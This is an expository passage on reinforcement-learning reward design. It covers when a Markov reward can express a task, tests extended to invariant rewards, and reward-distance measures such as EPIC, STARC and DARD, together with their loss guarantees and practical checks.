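As noted earlier, some tasks fail even when the reward can use the whole state. Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and chooses between actions 1 and 2 in each. Write J₁₂ for the return from taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The designer wants the agent to take different actions in the two states, so J₁₂ and J₂₁ should both be higher than J₁₁ and J₂₂. But each state contributes separately to the return, so

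J₁₂ + J₂₁ = J₁₁ + J₂₂

and no reward can make both numbers on the left larger than both on the right. Abel and colleagues give a more familiar task of this kind: always moving in the same direction across a grid, where any direction will do.

Their test for an ordering of policies has three steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of each policy in the ordering.
2. Turn each requirement into a linear condition on the unknown rewards. If policy 1 should beat policy 2, its return must be higher by at least a margin m. If they should tie, their returns must be equal.
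3. Find the rewards that make m as large as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

If the largest m is positive, the rewards found express the task; otherwise, no reward does. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many allowed reward values is NP-hard, so this efficiency depends on letting rewards take any value.

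To test whether a reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Comparing every pair would take too long. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours. The smaller test works because a series of improvements, each in one state, leads from any policy to an optimal one. If every acceptable policy beats all the unacceptable neighbours, no such series can leave the acceptable set, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through one of these neighbours before it enters the acceptable set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable one, so the starting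 policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

### Adding invariance to the test

The extension to invariant rewards is a derivation made here, not a result of Abel and colleagues. Add the condition

R((x, b), a) = R((x, b′), a)

for every x, a and pair of backgrounds. These conditions are linear too, so the problem is still a linear program. An equivalent and smaller version uses r(x, a) as the unknowns and marginal occupancies in place of full ones. The shortcut for acceptable sets still works, because an invariant reward is an ordinary reward on the full state and the argument about improvements applies to it.

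Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green at every step, and the only acceptable policy is to obey it. The neighbouring policies are to always go and to never go. The table gives the average reward per step, where u and v are the rewards for going and waiting under an invariant reward.

| Policy | Reward that sees the light | Invariant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | ½ R(green, go) + ½ R(red, wait) | ½ u + ½ v |
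| Always go | ½ R(green, go) + ½ R(red, go) | u |
| Never go | ½ R(green, wait) + ½ R(red, wait) | v |

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice in the middle column is 1 for obeying and 0 for disobeying, which gives a margin of ½. With the invariance condition, the test requires

½ u + ½ v ≥ u + m and ½ u + ½ v ≥ v + m

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2m, so no positive margin exists and the task fails.

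*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) helps explain such failures. Given finite lists of good and bad policies, some reward puts all the good ones above a threshold and all the bad ones below it exactly when no mixture of the good occupancy measures equals a mixture of the bad ones. For invariant rewards, the same condition applies to marginal occupancies. Here an equal mixture of always going and never going has the same marginal occupancy as obeying, so no invariant reward can put obeying above the threshold and the other two below it. The designer therefore needs a retained feature that distinguishes obeying from this mixture, such as the damage sensor from the earlier example.

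Miura also shows that several rewards, each with its own threshold, can express more tasks than a single reward can. In the alternating example with γ = 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its discounted count of action 2 is at least 2 and at most 8, which requires two rewards. Using several rewards does not help with the traffic light, because obeying and disobeying tie under every invariant reward.

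A pass covers only the policies in the task. For example, with the light that is green 80% of the time, a task that requires only that obeying beat disobeying will pass, even though never stopping scores higher than obeying. The test also requires the transition probabilities and a table of all the states, so it suits small models of a problem better than a robot with a camera. Abel and colleagues show how to combine the conditions from several environments in one linear program. Adding the invariance conditions to that program would test whether a single invariant reward works in all of the environments.

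### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sometimes the designer has both a true reward, perhaps an expensive one, and a candidate to replace it. Subtracting one from the other can mislead, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing the ranking of policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that allows for this. It first replaces each reward with

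C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn independently at random. The added averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

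*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore changes in how reward is spread over next states, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance converts two rewards to a standard form, scales them to a standard size and measures the distance between the results. Unlike EPIC, it uses the environment's transition probabilities.

The table compares the true traffic-light reward with four others, using distances calculated here for γ = 0.9, equally likely colours and random actions. The STARC distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

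| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards doubled | 0 | 0 |
| Potential shaping based on the colour | 0 | 0 |
| A bonus of 2 whenever the light is green | 0.51 | 0 |
| A reward for going, whatever the colour | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The bonus for green matters only if the driver can switch the light. STARC accounts for the driver's inability to do so, whereas EPIC ignores the dynamics. The designer should therefore choose between the two distances based on where the agent will operate. Both distances correctly treat the reward for going as unrelated to the true reward.

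### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K again measures coverage. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. Even with K = 1 and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16 when γ = 0.99.

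They also built a reward, "Mirage", to show what happens when coverage is poor. In a maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned by regression, and the last column gives the average true return of agents trained on each reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | True return |
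|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random behaviour rarely reached the spot and expert behaviour hardly ever did, so Mirage looked better than the learned reward in both cases. Mixing the two revealed Mirage's flaw, because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual path.

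STARC distances have stronger guarantees. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the largest possible loss, as a share of the range of true returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC lacks this property, partly because its bound on the loss depends on the size of the reward rather than the range of returns. Shaping can make a reward large without changing that range.

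In randomly generated environments with 32 states, the distance between rewards correlated with actual loss at 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put the five test rewards in the right order, so they were more useful for ranking candidate rewards than for certifying one.

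*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where their values are arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to compare rewards on more plausible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) found that both methods become unreliable when the data contains only a small share of the transitions, and it introduced a version that is more reliable on such data. The share can be small even in a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the at least 10,000 conceivable transitions.

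Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be right. But a large group is weak evidence about invariance, because rewards that all ignore the same feature can agree closely and share a mistake.

### Checks that need only part of the true reward

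A designer without a complete true reward can still ask people to judge selected situations. A useful check is to change the background while holding the retained features and the action fixed. If a learned reward changes, it isn't invariant. If people's judgements change, the cause may be only a harmless background term, so it is better to ask how much people prefer one action to another and check whether their answers change with the background.

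The answers also give a lower limit on ε. Suppose the advantage of one action over another changes by D when the background changes. Any invariant reward must be wrong by at least D/4 for at least one of the four combinations of action and background, even after subtracting a term that depends only on the background. Carrying an umbrella is better by 3 in the rain and worse by 1 when it is dry, so D is 4 and ε is at least 1, the value found earlier.

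This check can miss rare cases. If 300 randomly chosen situations show no change, up to about 1% of all situations could still show one (at 95% confidence), and optimisation may lead the agent to those situations. Edited scenes can also be inconsistent. For example, turning a light red in a photograph while the cross traffic stands still creates a situation that drivers seldom meet.

Comparing marginal occupancies requires only recordings of good and bad behaviour, not judgements of reward. The designer removes the background from the recordings and compares how often each combination of x and a occurs. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies is the most that any invariant reward between 0 and 1 can separate the two behaviours per step. If the result is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, their returns under such a reward can differ by at most 1 out of 100, however different their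 true returns are. Small differences take a lot of data to detect. Telling a frequency of 50% from one of 51% takes about 20,000 independent steps of each behaviour. The comparison also covers only bad behaviour that has been recorded.

When the reward uses learned features, the designer can train a probe to predict the information that the true reward depends on, as Pendharkar did with the bit in the corner of the image. A simple probe may fail because the information is present in a form it cannot decode. It may also succeed for the wrong reason, such as by inferring a red light from stationary cars, so the test data should include red lights without stationary cars and stationary cars without red lights. Even if the probe finds the information, a reward computed from the features may ignore it.

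Finally, the designer can train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inspecting the examples with the most extreme rewards and those on which human and automated judges disagree. This catches errors that the agent has learned to exploit, but good behaviour in one environment does not prove that the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.
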